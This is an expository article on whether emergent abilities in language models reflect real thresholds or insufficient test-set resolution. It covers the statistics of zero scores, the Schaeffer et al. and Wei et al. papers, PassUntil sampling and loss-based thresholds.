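# The insufficient-resolution argument about emergent abilities in language models

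## Emergent abilities in 2022 and what a score of zero shows

The insufficient-resolution argument is a statistical objection to the idea that large language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. A small model that can answer one question in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, the same score as a model that can answer none. If that zero is taken to mean the ability is missing, the ability will seem to appear suddenly when a larger model starts to score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) give this as the lesser of two reasons to doubt a much-discussed set of results from 2022.

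### Loss, scaling laws and test scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11.

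Loss falls very regularly as developers add parameters, training data and computing power. A scaling law is a formula that describes this fall. It is usually a power law, under which every tenfold increase in the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by the same factor. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that this regularity makes investing in bigger models less risky, because a developer can predict the loss a model will reach on a given budget.

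Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but people mostly want to know whether a model can do a particular task. To find out, researchers score it on a set of n test items. If the model has to write out its answer, a common metric is exact match, which gives 1 when the output equals the target string and 0 otherwise. If the model picks from a list, the score is the share of correct picks, and the baseline is the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing (25% with four options). Under exact match, the chance level is usually close to zero.

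### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered dozens of tasks on which scores did not improve smoothly with scale as the loss does. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", which means that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the curve stays flat near the level of guessing up to some threshold, then climbs well above that level. Schaeffer and colleagues later identified sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining features of emergent abilities. Such an ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and nobody can tell from the earlier part of the curve at what scale this will happen.

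Multi-digit arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 became the standard example of an emergent ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports ten kinds of arithmetic test, each with 2,000 random problems that the model had to answer exactly. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit problems and 9–10% of five-digit ones. For three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues give 8% at 13 billion parameters and less than 1% for every version below 6 billion. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% lies between two neighbouring points on the graph.

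The threshold also differed between model families. On a related arithmetic test, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 rose above near-zero accuracy at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues likened the contrast between smooth loss and abrupt abilities to weather forecasting, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average. They also concluded that if harmless abilities can appear unexpectedly, harmful ones may too, and tests on small models would not reveal them in advance. This safety concern has sustained interest in the subject.

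Wei and colleagues pointed out that exact match can hide gradual progress on long answers, and on six of their tasks they found that the loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores had not moved. They judged measurement to be at best an incomplete explanation for emergence, partly because the same jumps appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their definition of emergence while noting the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it grows continuously under a finer metric.

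In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come mainly from metrics such as exact match, which make a steady improvement look sudden. They also argued that the test sets had too little resolution, about 1/n for a test of n items, to detect the low success rates of small models.

### The arithmetic of a zero

The definition of emergence refers to an ability being absent, but the researcher observes only a low score. To see how well a low score supports the claim that the ability is absent, let p be the true, unknown probability that the model answers an item correctly. The model fails one item with probability 1 − p and, if the items are independent, fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n.

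Take p = 0.001. The second column below gives the chance that such a model scores exactly zero.

| Test items n | Chance of a zero score if p = 0.001 | 95% upper bound on p after a zero score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0.15% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% |

The third column turns the question round: given a zero, how large could p still be? Any value of p that would make n straight failures very unlikely is hard to maintain. If "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%, the largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

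p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. To rule out a success probability of one in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Published scores of zero are easy to find. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) reports a test of whether ByT5, a family of models that read text byte by byte, could add before any special training. On 1,000 three-digit problems, the versions with 1.23 and 3.74 billion parameters scored 0.0, and the paper describes the family as having "little-to-no ability". That is a fair summary, since the bound on these two models' true success rate is at most about 0.3%. A smaller version, with 582 million parameters, got two of the 1,000 right. This doesn't show that the larger models were worse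 at addition, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2% scores zero on such a test about 14% of the time.

The small versions of GPT-3 are a slightly different case, because a score of "less than 1%" on 2,000 problems allows for up to 19 correct answers. On an axis that runs from 0 to 100%, readers can't distinguish 19 correct answers from none. Some scores that look like zero on the famous graphs may just be too small to see.

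The formula assumes the same p for every item, which is never quite true. If items vary in difficulty, the bound still holds for the average p, because a mixture of easy and hard items makes a score of zero less likely than the formula gives for that average. Dependence between items is a bigger problem because it can make the bound too tight. If 1,000 questions consist of 20 questions on each of 50 passages, and a model that misreads a passage fails all 20, the test provides much less information than 1,000 independent questions would.

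### Error bars that vanish

Ordinary error bars are misleading at a score of zero because they show no uncertainty. The textbook 95% interval for a score s measured on n items is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages over many independent items approximately follow a bell curve. When s = 0, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Read literally, this means the evaluation has shown with certainty that the model cannot do the task.

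Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this collapse in real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics competition. They also simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success probabilities. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true probability 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is drastic for success probabilities near zero. It looks mild in the paper because the simulated models had probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model with p = 0.001 on a 100-item test scores zero about nine times in ten, and each time the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which excludes the true value. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value only about one time in ten. A bigger test makes a score of exactly zero rarer, but it doesn't fix the formula, as the paper's advice about small samples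 might suggest. The interval at that score has zero width for every n.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval computes the spread from each candidate value of p instead of from the measured score. A Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all values of p are equally likely and updates on the results. For 0 correct out of 20, both give an upper limit of about 16%, and Clopper and Pearson's older exact method gives about 17%. With any of these limits, a score of zero is not proof that p is zero. The limits are a little above the 13.9% in the table because two-sided intervals allow only half of the 5% error at each end, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula and turns 3/n into roughly 3.7/n.

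### What failures cannot establish

A larger test lowers the upper bound on p but never brings it to zero. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, explains what this means for tests in which a model attempts every problem many times. One correct answer shows that the model's success probability on that problem is above zero. Repeated failures can't show that the probability is exactly zero, because a small enough positive probability could produce the same results. The share of problems the model has solved at least once is therefore a lower bound on the share it can ever solve. As long as some problems remain unsolved, the data give no useful upper bound on that share.

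Ye's example compares two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which was made by training the first further with reinforcement learning. Each model produced 128 answers to each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The original solved 89.06% of the problems at least once, and DeepScaleR solved 87.08%. The 95% intervals for the share of problems each model can ever solve run from those figures to 100%, so we cannot tell from these counts whether the extra training put some problems out of reach. The original failed every attempt at 116 problems, but its success probability on any one of them could still be 2.3%.

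The same data work quite well for a more modest question, which is what share of problems a model solves at least half the time. Ye's intervals for that share are 57–65% for the original and 67–72% for its successor. Failures stop being informative only at the very bottom of the scale.

However, proving that p is above zero may show little about a model's ability. The output layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, so if the evaluation samples from that full distribution, p is above zero for any answer, even for an untrained network. Many evaluations discard the least likely tokens first, and then p can be exactly zero. Guessing can also put p above zero. In GPT-3's three-digit addition test, both numbers ran from 0 to 999, and exactly 1,000 of the million possible pairs add up to 999. A program that always printed "999" would have p = 0.001 without adding anything.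 To call rare successes a weak form of the ability, one has to show that they occur more often than guesses like these would produce.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing, so only a score reliably above chance is evidence of ability. Showing this takes far more items than an exact-match test does. With four options, a test needs roughly 720,000 items to reduce its 95% margin of error to 0.1 percentage points, while under exact match, 3,000 items with no correct answers are enough to rule out p = 0.001.

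A score at chance, like a score of zero, is easy to read too much into. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues note that Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

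Failures alone therefore cannot refute the claim that a small model has a tiny amount of an ability. This protects the loosest form of the insufficient-resolution argument but also makes it nearly empty. A version that predicts a specific success rate can be tested. If a scaling law predicts that a model of a certain size succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the model would have only a 0.7% chance of failing 5,000 independent items in a row, so that many failures would count against the prediction.

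## The argument of 2023 and its test on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues derived a testable prediction of small models' success rates from the scaling law for loss.

### From loss to exact match

They start with a family of models whose loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants that researchers have to estimate for each family. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, that probability is

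per-token success = exp(−(c/N)^a),

which climbs towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and exact match requires all of them to be right. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the probabilities multiply:

exact-match success = [exp(−(c/N)^a)]^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a).

A long answer is therefore much harder to get right than a short one, and small gains per token eventually produce a large gain in the score. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this to tossing several biased coins and asking for heads on all of them. The same multiplication applies to a chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps without error only 0.5% of the time, but at 99% per step it does so 61% of the time.

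Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that real models do not make independent errors at a constant rate. This simplification probably makes the formula underestimate small models' accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40% of the tokens right on half the problems and none on the other half. Its average per-token success is 20%, so the formula predicts it will get 0.03% of five-token answers entirely right. The true figure is 0.5%, because all the successes come from the easier half.

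### Why test-set size comes second

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent emergence primarily to the metric, secondarily to the small test set, and thirdly to having too few large models on the graph. The AI news site The Decoder quoted an earlier wording in which the shortages of test items and large models were both partial causes.

An example with five-token answers shows why the metric comes first.

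| Per-token success | Loss | Average wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact-match success | Chance of a zero score, 100 items | Chance of a zero score, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% | 97% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% | 4% | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, but exact match rises by 3 percentage points at the first step and 30 at the second. Under exact match, the weakest model's expected score is so low that the model usually gets zero on a test of 100 items. The small test set would matter little if the metric counted correct tokens instead. The weakest model would get about 100 of the 500 tokens right over 100 answers, so nobody would conclude that it had no ability.

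Adding test items does not undo the effect of the metric. Even with unlimited items, exact-match success in this example goes from 0.03% to 3% to 33%, which still looks like a sudden rise on an ordinary graph. A larger test set can show that the seemingly flat part of the curve slopes upward, which helps determine whether the ability was absent and whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

The appendix gives the wrong resolution for accuracy. A test with n answers of L tokens each contains nL tokens, so it can measure the error rate per token in steps of 1/(nL). Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same resolution to accuracy, but each answer is scored as a single 0 or 1, so the correct resolution is 1/n, as they state in the main text. For 100 answers of five tokens, accuracy moves in steps of 1%, not 0.2%. The correction slightly strengthens their argument, because small test sets measure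 accuracy more coarsely than the appendix implies.

### The test on GPT-3

If the formula is right, small models should score above zero on a large enough test set, and their scores should rise with model size as the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, where a computer can generate new problems and their answers. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, and each prompt contained two worked examples.

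With additional problems in the test set, every model scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell by about the same factor with each extra token in the answer. The second finding confirms the formula more specifically, because a little lucky guessing could explain nonzero scores but would not obviously produce this pattern.

Neither the preprint nor the final conference version states how many problems the test used or explains the error bars. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* redrew the graphs without standard deviations because the data were missing. These omissions matter because the argument is about sample size. The graph of the formula's predictions extends down to an accuracy of one in a million, and a researcher would need about three million problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate.

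OpenAI's results from 2020, on 2,000 problems per task and with 50 worked examples in the prompt, suggest that the two tasks differ in how much they needed extra test data. On two-digit multiplication, the same four model sizes scored 2.9%, 2.9%, 6.1% and 29.2%, so even the small models were well above zero. On four-digit addition, the three smaller models got one, zero and three problems right, and the largest got 510. Insufficient resolution is therefore a serious explanation for the addition curve, but it hardly matters for the multiplication curve.

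*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises a different objection, which is that the graphs for the larger test sets use a logarithmic axis. This gives the step from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the step from 10% to 100%, so a large jump can look like part of a steady climb. By the survey's reading, accuracy on the longer answers still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. The objection is fair about sharpness, and the 2023 paper's statement that emergence "evaporates" with better statistics is too strong. But a logarithmic axis is the right choice for checking whether small models score above zero, because 0.03% and 0% look the same on an ordinary axis.

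### Nonzero, above chance, predictable

The test on GPT-3 bears on three easily confused claims: small models have a nonzero probability of success, they do better than chance, and their success rate rises predictably with scale. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

Nonzero success is almost guaranteed if the evaluation samples from the model's full distribution over tokens (temperature 1). At temperature 0, the model always outputs its most likely token, so a nonzero score means that this procedure produced the correct answer to at least one problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers at both temperatures.

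Showing that a model beats chance is harder. For additions of two 4-digit numbers, a program that always answers 10,999, the most common sum, is right one time in 9,000, much as the earlier program always prints "999". On 10,000 problems it would average about one correct answer and get four or more about 3% of the time, so a small model needs at least four correct answers before this kind of guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. Without the number of problems, readers cannot check how far the smallest models exceeded such a threshold.

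Only the claim that success rises predictably supports forecasting. According to the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals L(c/N)^a, so every tenfold increase in N multiplies that logarithm by the same factor. Accurate scores for two small models would be enough to draw the whole curve. A score of zero is useless because its negative logarithm is infinite, and a score based on a handful of correct answers is nearly as useless.

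In the 2020 addition test, GPT-3 got 3 of the 2,000 problems right at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 at 13 billion. The formula's curve through these two scores predicts 5.5% at 175 billion parameters, but the real score was 25.5%. The test was too small to predict this jump or to refute the formula. Three correct answers are compatible with a true success probability anywhere between 0.03% and 0.44%, which gives forecasts from 0.3% to 29%, even if we treat the score at 13 billion as exact. With a hundred times as many problems and the same success rates, the forecast would have narrowed to about 4–7%, and a real score of 25.5% would have been strong evidence against the formula.

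Schaeffer and colleagues did not make such a forecast. They already had the scores of all four models when they compared them with the formula, and they report that the scores match it "qualitatively". As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, they give no statistical test of the match. Their choice of models also has the third problem on their list. They had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold increase, and most of the rise in OpenAI's addition scores occurs in that gap.

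All the direct evidence about test-set size also comes from just two arithmetic tasks and one family of models. The paper's other experiments change the metric, not the number of test items. One re-scored Google's LaMDA on tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models, and others produced artificial "emergence" in image models by scoring them more harshly. Several of the language models with claimed emergent abilities, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not run them on more items.

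Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because the answers are several tokens long and the supply of problems is large, although there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100 to multiply. On a multiple-choice test, adding items may not reveal any improvement. The probability of the correct option may rise slowly as models get larger, but the score on that item stays at zero until the correct option becomes the most probable. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice metric, and the test with larger samples covered only exact match.

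The experiment shows that, on these tasks, a low score for a small GPT-3 model was not evidence that the ability was absent, and that the effect of answer length was roughly what the formula predicts. It does not show whether someone with only the small models could have predicted the largest model's score.

Schaeffer and colleagues state that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities", and that only some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages. In the May 2023 preprint, they concluded that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, but they softened this in the final version to say that it can explain them.

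Schaeffer made stronger claims in public. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer attributes the mirage only to the choice of metric, leaving out the paper's argument about test-set size, and says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The GPT-3 experiment cannot support that second claim, because it did not involve predicting any model's score in advance.

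### Wei's reply and other reservations

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He defended exact match, arguing that it often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does not help test whether the model can add, and any rule for how much credit to give would be arbitrary.

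This is a good reply to the argument about metrics, but it doesn't answer the argument about resolution. A researcher who adds test items still uses exact match but measures it more finely. If users care about completely correct answers, a model that gives one in 3,000 attempts is slightly better for them than a model that never gives one.

Wei also considers the objection that curves would look smooth if researchers trained models of more sizes. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to be far better than one with 1,000,000. Wei accepts this in principle, but replies that performance would still be flat up to some threshold, so extrapolating from the flat points would not predict the later rise. Wei notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, while other behaviours are unpredictable even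 from models trained with half the computing power.

Adding model sizes and adding test items solve different problems. Extra sizes add points along the horizontal axis, but if the test is too coarse, the added small models will score zero like the others. Extra items make each existing point more accurate. Wei does not directly address test-set size in the post, so it remains unclear whether the flat points are really flat or only look flat on a small test. Wei does mention that accuracy "is often 0", as a reason to plot the error rate when using a logarithmic axis. But a plot of error rates hides the differences at issue, because errors of 99.97% and 100% fall on almost the same spot.

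Wei has a stronger case on tasks where performance declines over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. Under the formula, exact match rises whenever per-token success rises, so a steadily falling loss on the task cannot produce a real decline. Noise could produce an apparent decline on a small test, but a real one will persist when items are added. Wei also points to a task of transcribing speech sounds in the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which the loss itself bends sharply, contrary to the formula's starting assumption that it follows a smooth trend.

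Both sides accept that chance may have produced some of the reported jumps. Wei allows that some emergent abilities may be the result of noise but considers many others very solid. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few curves might jump by luck. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. Small test sets, which can hide a gradual rise in ability, also make false jumps more likely because scores based on fewer items fluctuate more.

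Two researchers raised further doubts in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, a 2024 article in Quanta Magazine. One of them, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that the work does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. The formula partly predicts which metrics will do so, since it gives sharper rises for longer answers. Predicting when would require estimating c and a from small models before the rise. Windows on Theory adds that for many practical tasks, nobody knows in advance how to break the task into steps with predictable success rates, so even an accurate forecast of the loss may not show which tasks a larger model will solve.

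Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain even when the model makes a one-step prediction or the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports thresholds under continuous metrics. One-step predictions are a particular difficulty for the 2023 explanation because, when the answer is a single token, L equals 1 and exact-match success is the same as per-token success. No multiplication pushes a small model's score towards zero, so a test of ordinary size should detect any gradual improvement.

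## Sampling until small models succeed, and the thresholds that remained, 2023 to 2024

A computer can easily generate new arithmetic problems, but for most tasks a person has to write every new test item. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, instead raised the resolution by letting each model try every existing item up to 100,000 times. Later work on forecasting built on this approach and on the paper's main finding, that success rates far below 1% can rise in a regular way.

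### More samples instead of more items

Hu and colleagues accepted the resolution argument but rejected the metric argument. They saw little use in switching to a continuous metric, because a developer who wants to know how many programs will run can't tell that from a loss of 1.0. They credited Schaeffer and colleagues only with the metric argument, although the earlier paper makes both.

A first trial used four open models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two BIG-Bench tasks, naming a film from a row of emoji and working out dates. With one random sample per item, the models named none of the 41 films and got at most two of the 50 dates right. With 10,000 samples per item, each model got 31 to 39 films and 37 to 46 dates right at least once.

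At this resolution, accidental matches start to affect the results. An answer counted as correct if it contained the film's title, and some titles are common words. Large and small models produced these words about equally often, so Hu and colleagues removed nine such films from the original 50. They later dropped three date questions that revealed their own answers.

Extra samples and extra items reduce different errors. If researchers draw n items from a large pool and the model answers each K times, the variance of the average score is

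V/n + W/(nK),

where V is the variance of the success probability from item to item, and W is the average of p(1 − p). Extra samples shrink only the second term. Suppose a small model has a real chance on just one film in 100. A set of 41 films has a 66% chance of containing none of these, and then no amount of sampling will reveal the ability. For a fixed number of attempts, new items are therefore statistically better. Samples are cheaper, though, and they give a success probability for each item, which a single attempt cannot.

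### The bias in stopping at a success

The procedure, PassUntil, samples a model's answers to one item, checking each with a program, until r answers have been correct. If this took K samples, the estimated success probability is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 500th sample gets an estimate of 1/500, or 0.2%. Harder items therefore get more samples. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at 100,000 samples, or 10,000 for programming problems.

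They also offered a proof that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. What the proof establishes is that r divided by the expected number of samples equals p. A researcher who runs the procedure once has a single K instead of that expectation, and the average of r/K is higher than p. For r = 1 it is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

At p = 0.001 this comes to 0.0069, almost seven times the true value, because of occasional early successes. One time in a thousand, the first sample is correct and the estimate is 100%, which alone adds 0.001 to the average, as much as p itself. With r = 2, the average is still about twice the true value.

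Statisticians have long known about this bias. Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, warns that it can be considerable when r is small, and gives (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the unbiased alternative. That works for r = 2. For r = 1, the only unbiased estimate of p is 1 if the first sample succeeds and 0 otherwise, which doesn't use any of the later samples.

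Stopping at the first success does suit estimating the logarithm of p, which scaling laws usually require. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) proves that −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) is the only estimate based on this stopping rule that is correct on average for ln p.

The appendix to the PassUntil paper contains no correction for the bias, which grows as success gets rarer. At a true success rate of one in 100,000, the average estimate would be more than eleven times the true rate. The bias would therefore inflate small models' estimated success rates most and make growth look too slow. The appendix lists estimates for two programming problems at six model sizes, and all of them are multiples of 1/1,600. One is 3/1,600, which neither 1/K nor 2/K can equal. These estimates look like they came from counting successes in 1,600 samples, which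 would not produce the bias. How much the bias affected the results for the other tasks is unknown.

### Forecasting a larger model

Hu and colleagues derived their forecasting formula from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on token i of the answer equals b_i × N^(−a), and b is the sum of the b_i, then

success probability = exp(−bN^(−a)).

This is the curve from the 2023 mirage paper with the answer length folded into b. The derivation no longer assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, because it uses the probability of each token given the tokens before it. It still assumes that every token improves at the same rate a and that its loss can fall to zero. It also assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than all the others, which is doubtful for programming, where many different programs pass the same tests. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line, which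 is easy to fit and extend:

ln(−ln(success probability)) = ln b − a ln N.

To test it, they trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They used the six smaller models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to forecast the score of the largest. The tests were the film and date tasks and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI on which a program must pass every unit test. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the average score. They made the other by fitting a curve to each item and averaging the results, because the score on an easy problem can be near its maximum at a model size where the score on a hard one has barely begun to rise.

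| Task and training data | Measured score, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Dates, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Films, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

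The percentages in brackets are relative to the measured score.

This is better evidence for the resolution argument than the GPT-3 experiment. The smallest code model solved HumanEval problems at a rate of about one in 10,000, so with one attempt at each of the 164 problems it would score zero 98% of the time. The scores of the six smaller models lay close to a straight line on a log-log scale, and the line gave a usable forecast for a model left out of the fit.

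The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract partly reflects luck. Even with 10,000 programs per problem, chance could move the measured score by about 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points, and the forecast missed by only 0.003. The errors in the other rows are a better guide to the method's accuracy. On the film task, the more elaborate method did worse than the simple one.

The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the single fitted curve for HumanEval rises only from 4.4% to 6.5% between them, so even a crude forecast would have been close. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try models of 10 billion parameters or more.

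The per-item forecasts also relied partly on a continuous metric, the loss on a reference answer. On some hard problems, the small models succeeded too rarely to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues forecast the loss and converted it to a success probability, using the relationship they had observed on easier problems. They argue that loss can improve a forecast but cannot replace direct measurement, and that with enough computing power they would not need the loss forecasts. That is reasonable, but their most accurate results came from combining the two kinds of measurement.

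### Growth faster than the law

Some tasks did not follow the law even with finer measurement. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks called "unnatural in-context learning", in which a model must infer an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, success rose faster than the law predicts, and the line on the double-logarithmic scale bent downwards. They called this accelerated emergence.

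Suppose a model's success probability is 0.01% at 100 million parameters and 1% at a billion. The negative logarithm has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6, and the law predicts that it will halve again to 2.3 at 10 billion parameters, which is a success rate of 10%. Under accelerated emergence it falls faster, and the actual success rate could be 50%. The forecast would then be badly wrong even though both smaller models had measurable success rates. Better resolution can therefore show that an ability was not absent in small models, but may still not make its growth predictable.

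According to the main text, the smallest one or two models never succeeded on the remaining three tasks, even after 100,000 samples per question. The appendix describes two tasks this way and notes that performance on a two-digit arithmetic task got worse with model size. With 20 questions per task, a complete failure means two million wrong answers, which puts the average success probability on those questions below about 1.5 in a million. A slightly undersized test set no longer explains the result, and for a forecaster the models might as well have no ability.

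Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning cannot account for the acceleration. If each step follows the law at its own rate, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the whole chain, so growth slows relative to the law. They present this as a refutation of the idea that multi-step reasoning causes emergence, but the proof only rules out such reasoning as a cause of growth faster than the law. A chain of steps still produces a curve that looks flat and then climbs on an ordinary graph, which is what most people meant by emergence in 2022.

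Their own explanation involves circuits, parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation. Suppose a model contains several circuits for the same task, each following the law with its own constants, and the model's success probability is that of its best circuit. A circuit that starts well but improves slowly determines the scores of small models. At some size a faster-improving circuit overtakes it, and the line becomes steeper. The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule.

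The support for this is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a two-circuit curve to the scores, and it fit better than a straight line. But the curve has four adjustable constants, two more than the line, and there were at most seven model sizes to fit. They did not look for the circuits inside the models or use the curve to forecast a score, and they call their own validation superficial.

A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce the same bend. For example, a test might have one very easy question and 19 hard ones, all of which follow the law exactly with a = 0.5. If b is 0.1 for the easy question and 10 for each hard one, the average scores at N = 1, 10 and 100 are 4.5%, 8.9% and 40%. Fitting the law to the first two averages predicts only 15% for the third. Hu and colleagues had fitted a separate curve to each HumanEval problem to avoid this kind of error. On the in-context tasks they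 used only averages, assuming that questions testing a single skill differ little in difficulty.

### A threshold above the guessing floor

PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores close to zero. On a multiple-choice test, a model with no knowledge will soon guess the right option, and more samples just estimate more precisely how often it guesses correctly. Hu and colleagues left such tests to future research, and the strongest evidence for real thresholds appeared on those tests.

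In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies during training, and scored them on 12 test sets in English and Chinese. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight test sets, but on the other four they did not rise above the level of guessing until loss had fallen to about 2.2. That threshold applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

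One of the four was MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 25% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, which could hide a good deal of progress. Du and colleagues used the full test set of 14,042 questions, which lowers the standard error to 0.37 points, so a true score of 27% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Insufficient resolution could still hide an improvement of half a point, but it is a poor explanation for the flat stretch as a whole.

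Du and colleagues also recorded the probability of the correct option on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam set of 1,346 questions. This probability can rise without changing the accuracy, but it too began to improve only once the loss had fallen below the threshold. The choice of metric therefore does not explain the threshold either.

Their third metric, the Brier score, shows why a continuous metric also needs a guessing floor. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its error without getting any better at identifying the right answer. On MMLU, the Brier score fell before the threshold, but only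 towards 0.75.

Du and colleagues used this to reply to the 2023 paper, in which Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored LaMDA on BIG-Bench tasks with the Brier score and found smooth improvement. By Du and colleagues' reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown. That reading is less certain than their own measurements because they had to infer how the earlier paper scaled its scores.

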